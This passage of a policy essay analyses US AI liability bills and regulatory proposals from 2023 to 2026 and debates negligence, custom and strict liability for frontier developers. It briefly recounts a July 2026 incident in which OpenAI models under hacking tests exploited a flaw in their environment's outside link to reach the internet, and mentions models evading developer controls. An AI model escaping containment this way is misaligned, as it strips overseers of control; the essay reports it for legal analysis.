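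The AI Agent Accountability Act would address this gap for two groups, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*:

- An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss through hacking. Software has no state of mind in law, so a court would presumably look for the recklessness in the operator's conduct.
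- A developer would be liable if it failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking when it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent was capable of it.

The developer's obligation is close to a duty of care for a single type of harm. The July 2026 escape illustrates how it might work. By OpenAI's account, as *AI Gone Rogue* relates it, the company was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, in an environment with one indirect link to the outside world. The models found a flaw in the software that provided this link and used it to reach the internet. OpenAI would have difficulty denying that it knew the models might be able to hack, since it was testing them for that ability. The outcome would depend on whether a test environment with that link, and with whatever monitoring OpenAI had in place, was a reasonable safeguard.

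Under this bill, the US attorney general and state attorneys general could seek court orders against operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence. Unlike the AI LEAD Act, it would let courts issue orders against attempts before any damage occurs. Hacking victims, including companies, could probably also use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's existing right to sue.

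Murphy says that company heads would have to "develop responsibly or face prison time". Prison is a severe penalty for failing to notice something one had "reason to know", a standard close to negligence. Criminal law usually requires more, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus event that Keith (2026) covered in *Panel* warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent did something unlawful. Congress could address this concern by requiring recklessness for criminal liability and keeping the lower standard for civil claims.

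On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by their AI agents. Third parties can already sue for negligence, so how much such a law would help them depends on whether it makes it easier to prove what the company did wrong, to show that the company could have foreseen what the agent would do, or to recover purely financial losses.

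### Immunity under the RISE Act

By contrast, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposed in June 2025 to shield AI developers from some civil lawsuits when licensed professionals use their products. In return, her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which is unrelated to New York's RAISE Act, would require developers to publish technical information about their models. Lummis argued that professionals are ultimately responsible for their advice and decisions. NBC News reported that the immunity would not extend to recklessness or wilful misconduct, and that the bill would not govern other areas such as self-driving cars.

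Suppose a doctor relies on a model that misreads a scan because the developer tested it carelessly. Under the RISE Act, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer, unless the carelessness amounted to recklessness. Under the AI LEAD Act, the patient could sue the developer, and the doctor could usually leave that federal case but could still face a malpractice claim under state law. The RISE Act's approach makes sense where the professional can check the model's work, but less so as models become better than their users at the task, because the doctor then has little chance of catching the error.

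The RISE Act's immunity would matter less for catastrophic harm than it might appear, because it depends on a licensed professional being involved. If a criminal used a model to attack a power grid, the developer would have the same duty as it would without the Act.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Duty or standard | Defendant | Harm | Who could sue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework | None specified | AI companies | Privacy and civil rights breaches, other recognised harms | Oversight body and injured people | Outline, September 2023 |
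| AI LEAD Act | Reasonable care in design and warnings, plus warranty and strict liability | Developers and some deployers | Physical, property, financial, reputational and emotional | Individuals, classes, US and state attorneys general | Introduced September 2025 |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Similar to the AI LEAD Act, plus a chatbot duty of care | Developers and some deployers | Similar to the AI LEAD Act | Injured people; the Federal Trade Commission for the chatbot duty | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
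| AI Agent Accountability Act | Reasonable safeguards for developers, recklessness for operators | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking | US and state attorneys general, probably victims | Announced October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Clearer liability for agents' conduct | Developers | Harm by AI agents | Injured people, including third parties | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| RISE Act | Immunity short of recklessness, on conditions | Developers (protected) | Errors in professional work | Clients could still sue the professional | Introduced June 2025 |

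## Federal proposals that put developers under a regulator

Other federal proposals rely on a regulator that can step in before anyone suffers harm. Most would require developers to get a licence, publish plans or submit to audits. The exception is a bill that three senators negotiated in September 2026, which reportedly contained a duty of care. As of December 1, 2026, the senators do not appear to have released any text.

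### The Romney-Reed-Moran-King framework

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (Democrat) and Angus King (independent) published a short framework on "extreme" AI risks, meaning the risks that AI could help people carry out biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks.

The senators proposed oversight at three stages. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would report on their customers. Developers would notify an oversight body before training a frontier model and build in safeguards against the four kinds of attack. They would then need a licence to release the model, and the type of licence would determine how widely they could share it. The senators did not decide whether the oversight body should be a new agency or part of an existing one.

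The regulator would have licensed a developer only if its safeguards were sufficient, so it would have judged how good they were as well as whether they existed. A court makes a similar judgement when it decides whether a company took reasonable care, but the framework did not give the regulator a standard of reasonable care to apply.

The four senators' framework did not address civil liability, including whether victims could sue a developer that broke the rules or whether a licence would protect a developer from a lawsuit. Blumenthal and Hawley's outline, published seven months earlier, had combined licensing with a right to sue. Courts usually treat regulatory approval as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive, so ordinary negligence law would probably have continued to apply. In December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, introduced a bill based on the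 framework. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

### The Senate negotiation over a duty of care

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

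Almost everything known about the bill's contents comes from people who spoke to Reuters anonymously for stories on September 11 and 14:

| Reported provision | Who described it |
|---|---|
| A "duty of care" for developers of the most advanced models | Two Senate aides |
| Companies must design products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks" | One Senate aide |
| The government could block the release of models it considers unsafe | One Senate aide and a source familiar with the talks |
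| Federal courts would have a role in any decision to block a release | A Senate aide and a lobbyist |
| The commerce secretary could demand evidence of reasonable steps to prevent harm | A Senate aide and a lobbyist |
| The secretary could send government auditors to test products | A Senate aide and a lobbyist |
| States could not enforce some of their own AI laws | Two Senate aides |

The senators' public statements were much vaguer. Cruz wrote that he was working with the other two on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which leaves out cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. Klobuchar said she wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Neither statement mentioned a duty of care.

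The two stories describe slightly different duties. The duty in the first might not require competence, because a company could design its products with the goal of preventing catastrophe and still do it badly. The second refers to reasonable steps, a term from negligence law, but Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable.

The reported plan would also require a developer to show the commerce secretary that it was careful, whereas in a negligence suit the injured person must prove that the company was careless. British workplace law has a similar rule, under which an employer accused of breaching its general duty must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Such a rule suits AI because the developer holds most of the evidence.

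Neither story mentions a fine for carelessness or a right for injured people to sue. The only reported sanction is the power to block a release, which would do little about a model that a company uses only internally. Companies could challenge a blocking decision in federal court, but the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have.

President Trump said on September 14 that existing law was adequate, which suggested he would not sign the bill. The talks had stalled by September 29, when *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Cruz as saying there was no bipartisan agreement yet. He expected the committee would be unable to consider a bill until the "lame duck", the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January.

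The reason for the delay is unclear. In October the financial news service Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report by the political newsletter Punchbowl that the senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. This account is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources, so it is weak evidence that the company held up the bill.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which was introduced in July as H.R. 9925. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to oversee frontier developers and would place the heaviest duties on the developers that spend the most.

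Large developers would have to "write, implement, comply with", and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Much of the framework would describe how the developer sets its risk thresholds, tests models against them, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and protects the weights from theft. An outside auditor would check every year whether the developer had followed its framework. A developer that broke the framework could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

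The under secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and each framework must conform to them, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office. However, the bill's list of framework requirements does not mention the under secretary's rules, and the penalties apply to violations of the section containing that list. Courts would probably read the two sections together, but a developer could argue that it had met every requirement that carries a penalty.

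The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants those minimum requirements to be demanding. In its August blueprint for federal legislation, ARI (2026) argued that the government should hold every published framework to federal standards that define what is adequate. If the under secretary wrote such standards and courts enforced them, the duty to have a framework would partly become a duty to take care.

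#### Licensed verifiers

The very largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the under secretary. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, notes that each developer would choose its own IVO. The IVO would assess whether the developer's precautions, including those for internal use, are good enough, and would report at least every six months.

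The bill's test is whether a model's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Negligence law also weighs costs against benefits, but the two tests can give different results. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring benefits worth $100 billion, and the model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. The model would pass the bill's test even if the developer left out a $10 million filter that would halve that chance. Leaving it out would look careless to a court, since the filter would prevent an expected $5 billion of damage. Conversely, a model with small benefits and a danger that nobody knows how to reduce would fail the bill's test, even if its developer had taken every reasonable precaution.

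A developer that receives a critical report has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done, or intends to do, to carry out the recommended corrections. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether those steps are adequate, and the developer must send that opinion to the under secretary. A redacted version of the verifier's report becomes public.

The bill penalises a developer for failing to hire a verifier, give it access, respond to it or publish its report, and for misleading the under secretary. It does not list inadequate safeguards as a violation. The requirement to respond implies that the developer will make corrections, but no provision clearly orders it to. The under secretary might fill this gap through the rules the bill calls for on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but the list of penalties does not mention breaches of those rules. As drafted,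 the bill may therefore allow a very large developer to carry on without making corrections after an unfavourable report.

That could still put considerable pressure on a company. Investors, customers and journalists would read the report, and a plaintiff could try to use it in a negligence suit to show that the company knew its safeguards were inadequate.

Verifiers would have their own reason to be strict, because the under secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards. The exception is if the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, but the developer failed to make it. In a press release carried by Capitol Releases, Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, welcomed a market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". Losing the licence would be the main form of accountability, since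 the bill gives verifiers immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

#### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that finds such a risk would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours.

The process has two stages:

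- The secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. The order lasts up to 45 days, and the developer can request a hearing at which the secretary must show adequate evidence.
- The secretary can then issue a final order, with written findings, for 90 days. Each renewal needs new findings.

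Courts could not review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully disobeyed one could go to prison for up to ten years.

An imminent catastrophic risk is loosely defined as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, this would let the secretary stop any model that presents such a risk today, even if the harm might be years away. Courts would probably read it more narrowly because the section concerns emergencies.

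An order under the FRONTIER Act would depend on how dangerous the model is, so a developer could receive one after taking every reasonable precaution. If the model presented no imminent catastrophe, the developer would not receive an order even if it had been careless. The developer may go ahead with a release until the secretary intervenes, whereas SB 1047 prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, whether or not an official had noticed.

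The federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the bill, federal officials, including the president, could suspend or otherwise restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk only by following the emergency procedure.

### Senator Cantwell's framework

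Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published six principles for AI legislation on October 7, 2026. She wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that mostly writes voluntary guidance, to develop enforceable safety standards for AI that could cause catastrophic harm. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), the standards would be measurable and cover weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and agents that escape from test environments. Under the framework, developers should not release a covered model until an independent audit has confirmed that it meets the standards.

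This would require more than planning and publication. A developer could not choose its own thresholds or use a well-written framework to excuse weak safeguards. However, if NIST's standards went out of date, a developer could pass the audit without addressing a newer, foreseeable danger that a general duty would cover.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out a similar approach, in which federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, much like biosafety levels for laboratories. According to the paper, courts face more uncertainty in deciding who is liable when there are no shared standards. Government standards could therefore support a duty of care by giving judges a benchmark for what a reasonable developer would do.

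Cantwell's outline comes closer to a duty of care. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* reports that it includes legal accountability for foreseeable harms. As with Blumenthal and Hawley's outline, that wording leaves open whether a careful company would be liable.

It is also unclear whether an audit would be mandatory before release. The libertarian Cato Institute's critique, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, points out that Cantwell's introduction makes an audit a condition of release, but the later section on auditing does not repeat the condition. Cato fears that a mandatory audit would amount to licensing and would threaten speech and innovation. The introduction shows that Cantwell wants the requirement, but she has not published a bill that would make it binding.

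### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Politico had reported the effort earlier that day, citing three people with knowledge of it. The details below come from news accounts of the draft and from a company spokesperson.

Developers would have to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain a "robust security programme". Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report any imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists, which involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's controls.

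The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act first and leave the courts to review the final order later. Anthropic's version gives a developer more protection against an unfounded or politically motivated order. The company's concern about such orders is understandable, since the government had forced it to suspend its models that summer. The disadvantage is delay, because the danger would continue while a judge tried to understand a technical dispute.

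On the evidence of the news accounts, Anthropic's bill would mainly require a developer to test, publish and be checked. The accounts mention no general duty of care and no penalty for releasing a model with poor safeguards. The closest requirement is for a robust security programme, but it concerns security, and the accounts do not explain who would decide what counts as robust.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. One likely weakness is that its evaluators would register, while the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would need a licence, which the under secretary could grant only after finding their methods adequate. Anthropic would be subject to the law it drafted, so lawmakers have good reason to examine what it left out. OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of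 Frontier AI*, would build a federal framework from existing state laws.

### After the November 2026 elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, so sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI LEAD Act.

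Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, ran for the San Francisco House seat that Nancy Pelosi is giving up. Even with him in the House, Trump could veto a federal version of his duty of care, as he could any other AI bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so if every member voted, Democrats would need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republican senators would have to support the bill before it reached the president.

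Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for requiring frontier developers to have a framework for managing risk. That makes a law like the FRONTIER Act more likely than one with a general duty of care, though the law firm considers the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain.

Trahan is already revising the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would widen incident reporting, add audits and disclosures for AI systems that help build their successors, and let states keep stricter laws. None of the reported changes would penalise a developer for inadequate safeguards.

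Cantwell chaired the Senate Commerce Committee until 2025, and MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* noted before the election that she could return as chair if Democrats won. Her standards and audits would then have a better chance of a committee vote than a bill led by Cruz, who loses the chairmanship. John Hickenlooper, another Democrat, wants strong third-party evaluation and a select committee on AI, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV. Cruz opposes the select committee but told the AP that senators from both parties were already talking about next year and that he hoped they would find common ground on catastrophic risk.

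## What reasonable care would require of a frontier developer

SB 1047 would have required reasonable care, and the bill that senators negotiated in September 2026 reportedly refers to reasonable steps. Neither phrase specifies how many weeks of testing are enough. In an ordinary lawsuit, a jury usually decides after an accident, with experts testifying for both sides, but under a statute with a regulator, an official may have to decide before anything has gone wrong. Both would turn to negligence law, where judges compare the cost of a precaution with the risk it removes and look at what the rest of the industry does.

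### The Learned Hand test

In January 1944 the barge Anna C, loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier with five other barges. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge's hull, and it sank. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the bargee, whose job was to look after it, had left 21 hours before it broke loose.

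In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the court had to decide whether a barge's owner was partly to blame for its sinking. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand put no numbers into his formula. He observed that a storm or a crowded harbour raises the risk, that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison", and that this bargee had no excuse for being away. The owner should have had somebody aboard during daylight working hours, so it had to bear a third of the loss.

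Lawyers now usually apply the test to one precaution at a time, so P is the amount by which that precaution would reduce the probability of harm.

Suppose a developer could spend $50 million on a system that detects users preparing a cyberattack and cuts them off, and that a successful attack would do $10 billion of damage (both figures are invented).

- If the system cuts the probability of the attack by 1 percentage point, it prevents an expected loss of $100 million (0.01 × $10 billion). That is more than $50 million, so leaving it out is negligent.
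- If the system cuts the probability by 0.1 percentage points, it prevents an expected loss of $10 million. Leaving it out is not negligent.

The break-even point is a cut of 0.5 percentage points. Nobody can yet measure the probability of an AI catastrophe that finely, because there is no long record of such events. The developer can measure part of it. Suppose its tests show that the system stops half of all attackers. If the chance of a successful attack without the system is 2%, the system cuts it by 1 point. If the chance is 0.2%, the same test result means a cut of only 0.1 points. That initial chance depends on how many capable criminals there are, whether they would choose this model and whether they would fail for some other reason, and no laboratory can test any of that. Choi points out that even NIST's risk management framework acknowledges a lack of consensus on "robust and verifiable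 measurement methods".

Two honest experts could give estimates of the risk that differ by a factor of ten, and the verdict would depend on which expert the jury believed. Jurors who have just heard about a $10 billion disaster may struggle to accept that the risk had looked like 0.2% beforehand. An official who acts before any disaster has the opposite problem, because the company can reply that nothing has happened.

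The uncertainty matters much less when a precaution is cheap. If the monitoring system cost $1 million, leaving it out would be negligent on either expert's estimate. Suppose instead that the developer could postpone a release at a cost of $2 billion. To justify that cost, the delay would have to cut the probability of a $10 billion harm by 20 percentage points, and neither expert thinks it would. For a $1 trillion harm, a cut of 0.2 points would be enough, and the experts would again disagree about whether the delay was worth it. Courts could apply the test fairly confidently to a company that skipped a cheap, well-known safeguard, but they would have far more trouble with the most important decision, whether to release a very dangerous model at all.

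### Custom and the tugboats without radios

A court that lacks these numbers can look at what other companies do. The leading case on the limits of that approach is the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), also written by Hand. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. With working radio receivers, the tugs would have received storm warnings in time to shelter in the Delaware Breakwater.

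Tugs commonly went without receivers, but the court held the tugs liable. It accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but added that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the decision rested on the cost of a receiver compared with the value of the lost cargo. Hand expressed this comparison as a formula 15 years later.

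Industry custom is still some evidence of what reasonable care requires. In the Anna C's case, Hand left open whether a custom of leaving barges unattended at night might determine what care was required during those hours. If every experienced operator omits a precaution, it may well be impractical or cost more than it appears to. That inference is weaker for frontier AI, where a handful of companies are racing one another and may all omit a safeguard because none wants to fall behind.

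The tugboat rule covers only devices that are "new and available". Shops sold radio receivers in 1928, whereas a safety method that exists only in a recent research paper is not available in the same sense. Choi thinks a reasonable developer would not have to adopt cutting-edge research until it was well established in practice. But a safeguard that one company has run successfully for a year looks quite like the radio, even if its competitors have not adopted it.

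### The factors in SB 1047

SB 1047 gave courts four considerations for judging whether a developer had exercised reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol
- how faithfully it implemented and followed the protocol
- whether the protocol, in quality and implementation, was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models
- the quality and rigour with which it investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

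All four were "relevant but not conclusive". A developer also had to consider industry best practices and guidance from NIST and other reputable standards bodies.

The list omits the cost of precautions and the probability of harm, though a court could still have weighed them. It focuses on how well a company planned and investigated, which a court can examine without deciding whether a risk was 2% or 0.2%.

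A developer's safeguards can match its rivals' and still be weak. For example, all the leading companies might train their models to refuse dangerous requests, yet outside testers might get past every company's refusals within an hour. It would help a developer in this position that it followed its protocol to the letter and that the protocol is comparable to the others, but the protocol's poor quality would count against it. Much would then depend on what the company did about the weakness. It would have a respectable defence if its staff had investigated stronger filters and found none that worked, but it would have been careless if they had never looked.

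No factor was conclusive, so the attorney general could have argued that the whole industry lagged, as the tug owners had. The developer would probably have lost if a stronger filter was available at a tolerable price, and would probably have won if nobody had a working filter.

The comparison with rivals would also have put pressure on companies over time, because once one developer adopted a better filter, every other protocol would start to look inferior. California's SB 53 now requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, so a plaintiff in an ordinary negligence case can already draw much of this comparison.

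### Choi's case for negligence

Choi favours negligence because it concerns the conduct of the people who design, test and maintain AI systems. In his view, laws that depend on computing power and lawsuits that depend on product defects let engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause. He welcomed SB 1047's duty clause as a step in the right direction, but said courts did not need to wait for it.

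He is much less sure how much care the law should require. Reasonable care works well where practitioners broadly agree. Software engineers have tried for a long time to define reasonable practice and have split into factions, with little evidence that any one approach is safer. Choi has somewhat more hope for AI, since its developers are few and use similar methods. He considers three alternatives:

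- Customary care, the standard for doctors and lawyers. A professional who follows an established school of thought, even a minority one, has taken enough care. Experts would have to tell the court what the custom is, and the court could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices. Choi suggests compiling lists of them, as others have started to do in cybersecurity.
- Utmost care, which innkeepers and common carriers such as railways owe their customers. Many courts doubt that they can tell degrees of care apart, and Choi fears that this standard would slide into strict liability.
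- Fiduciary care, which adds a duty of loyalty to the people whose data a company holds. He cannot see what it would change in a developer's daily work. It might mean collecting less data or testing more rigorously, or neither.

Choi leans towards customary care. That standard is dangerous because a developer with weak but typical safeguards would probably win by showing that it did what its whole profession does. Medicine has many practitioners, most of whom gain nothing from a low standard elsewhere, but in frontier AI a few competing companies would be setting the legal standard for themselves. A list of bad practices would help only if it could include things that every leading company does. Ordinary reasonable care, with custom as evidence, is vaguer but harder for the industry to control.

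### Safety documentation as evidence of care

Any of these standards would require evidence of what the company knew and considered, most of which is in the company's own files. Kierans and colleagues propose that developers keep comprehensive safety documentation and use it to demonstrate care. They argue that voluntary standards such as NIST's framework already have some legal force because courts can consult them when deciding what is reasonable. They want the framework to require records of how a company dealt with safety problems, including which risks it accepted and why.

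Research on nuclear security that involved judges, attorneys and insurers found that good governance records can significantly reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. A study of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster found that formal compliance coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of awkward facts. The comparison with AI is useful but imperfect, because nuclear engineers have decades of experience from which to judge whether a colleague's records make sense, while AI developers have very little.

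A developer's documentation can also be used against it in court. In the invented example, a memo that estimates the monitoring system's benefit at 0.1 percentage points supports the decision to leave it out, but with an estimate of 1 point the developer could lose the case. Cautious lawyers may therefore advise staff not to write down any estimate. SB 1047 would have discouraged this by making the quality of documentation a separate factor in assessing reasonable care, so missing documentation would have counted against the developer.

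The AI Frontiers commentary warns of the opposite failure, "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of safety. A court could check for this by asking whether the paperwork ever affected the company's decisions. If a company's tests repeatedly found serious problems but it never delayed or changed a release as a result, the tests are poor evidence of care.

### Ball's case for private certification

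Some critics would prefer that juries not decide what reasonable care requires. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Ball (2025) accepts that negligence law probably already applies to frontier developers, but he objects to holding them liable when their customers misuse a model and injure someone else.

Ball compares AI with electricity and the telephone network. A fraudster's victims cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks a technology that underlies nearly everything should have similar protection. Negligence depends on foreseeability, and intelligence is useful for practically every human activity, so he doubts that any misuse would count as unforeseeable. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence and starts selling the water. If the seller were liable for everything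 that people later did with their intelligence, the seller would soon go out of business.

He also has practical complaints:

- Plaintiffs pursue whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up, used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Ball expects that an injured American would sue Anthropic, however small its part in the harm.
- Judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first real safety standards, in whatever order the cases happened to arrive. One bad ruling could set American companies back by months in their competition with China.
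- By most estimates, only about half of the money that courts award in tort cases reaches the victims. The federal compensation programme for vaccine injuries is estimated to deliver 85%.

Ball's claim that any liability regime would probably amount to "*de facto* strict liability" is only about open-source and open-weight models. A developer can always protect a closed model better than an open one, so a plaintiff can always argue that the developer should have kept the weights private. An unsympathetic jury could well accept that argument, but strict liability does not follow from the Hand test. The burden of keeping a model closed includes the research and competition that everyone would lose. If those losses outweigh the reduction in risk, publishing the weights is not negligent.

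The spring analogy has a similar problem. A defendant is liable in negligence for foreseeable harm only if it also failed to take reasonable precautions. Car makers can foresee speeding, but they are not liable for every crash it causes. The water seller would be liable for skipping a worthwhile precaution, such as refusing to sell to a customer who had announced a plan to commit murder, but not for everything that happened after the sale.

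The comparison with utilities is stronger, though Ball himself notes that many of those industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country. Kierans and colleagues draw a comparison with nuclear operators, who remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators failed to provide adequate security. A frontier model that can help with weapons has something in common with both a phone line and a reactor, and it becomes more like a reactor as its capabilities grow.

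Ball proposes an alternative in which a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. Developers could choose to join one, which would certify them against its standards and audit them every year. Certified developers would be immune from tort claims over misuse by others, but the immunity would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct. If the commission found a private body negligent, it could revoke the body's licence, and every developer certified by that body would lose the immunity. This would give careful companies a reason to avoid a lax certifier. California's unsuccessful SB 813 offered developers a similar bargain.

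Under the scheme, a certifier would still have to judge whether the $50 million monitoring system was worth buying, without the probability needed to make that judgment. The certifier would at least have expert staff and decide before the attack. However, a certified developer that was careless, but not grossly careless, would owe victims nothing.

Ball suggests a compromise in which the immunity stops at a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that threshold, courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Plaintiffs in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness, so this presumption would protect developers only a little more than current law does.

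His objection does not cover models that escape. He writes that if an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and began defrauding people, the company "could and likely should" be liable. The July 2026 escape was close to that example, and OpenAI could be sued over it under his scheme.

### Weil's case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks reasonable care is too low a standard. In *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) argues that nobody knows how to build highly reliable frontier models, so a company could adopt every recognised precaution and still cause a catastrophe. To prove a breach, the attorney general would have to show that the company's safety plan was inadequate, which would be extraordinarily difficult if nobody had yet thought of a better one. Weil was criticising the spring 2024 draft of SB 1047, but his criticism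 applies with more force to the final bill, which set a lower standard.

Under strict liability, the developer makes the Hand calculation instead of the court. The developer in the example would pay for the $10 billion attack whether or not it had bought the monitoring system. It would therefore buy the system if it believed that doing so would reduce the probability of the attack by more than 0.5 percentage points, and no jury would have to estimate that reduction. It would also have a reason to invent precautions that a court would not know to demand. This is the best argument for strict liability, because it addresses the weakness of the Hand test.

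Weil finds a basis for strict liability in existing law. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, applies strict liability to an activity that is not in common usage and that creates a "highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care. Blasting is the standard example. Very few companies train models with more than 10^26 operations, so Weil has little difficulty showing that the activity is not in common usage. The risk is harder to establish, because courts have long experience of blasting accidents but would have to rely on forecasts for frontier AI. Unless a legislature settled the matter by statute, deciding whether strict liability applied would still depend on a probability that nobody can measure.

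Critics of strict liability say it would inhibit innovation. Weil replies that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a model that does more good than harm should still be profitable. This assumes that the developer collects most of the benefit, which Ramakrishnan doubts. Suppose a model would bring society $10 billion in benefits, of which the developer would earn $2 billion. Suppose also that it would cause an expected $3 billion in harm despite reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $1 billion and would withhold the model, even though releasing it would benefit society overall. Under a negligence rule, the developer would release the model and the victims would bear the $3 billion. Which result is worse depends on how large the harm is and who suffers it.

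Choi objects that strict liability is meant to make the better-informed party use its information. If developers do not know how to prevent harm at a sensible cost either, the liability is just a penalty. Weil would presumably answer that a penalty still gives them a reason to find out how, or to wait. Choi partly concedes this, accepting that strict liability is the natural choice for anyone who thinks AI is not ready for public release.

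Strict liability also deters poorly when a company cannot pay the full damages. A developer with only $2 billion to lose would treat the $10 billion attack as a $2 billion loss. Cutting the probability of the attack by one percentage point would then save it only $20 million in expected losses, so it would not spend $50 million on the monitoring system. Weil wants to require developers of hazardous models to carry insurance, with punitive damages for risks too large to insure. An insurer would have to be satisfied with the developer's precautions before writing an affordable policy, so a more cautious party would also have a say in them.

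### Strict liability in bills

Rhode Island's S 358, which did not pass, would have judged negligence by the model's conduct instead of the company's. According to AI Frontiers, a developer would have been liable if its model injured a non-user through actions that would be negligent or intentional if a human had performed them. Where a claim required a state of mind, such as intent, the court would have presumed that the model had it unless the developer proved otherwise.

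If an AI agent deleted a hospital's records while tidying a server, for example, the court would ask whether a careful human technician would have done that. Jurors can answer that question much more easily than they can assess a training process. The developer's diligence would not be a defence. The test is less helpful when a model does something no human could do, such as probing a million computers in an afternoon, because there is no ordinary human standard to compare it with.

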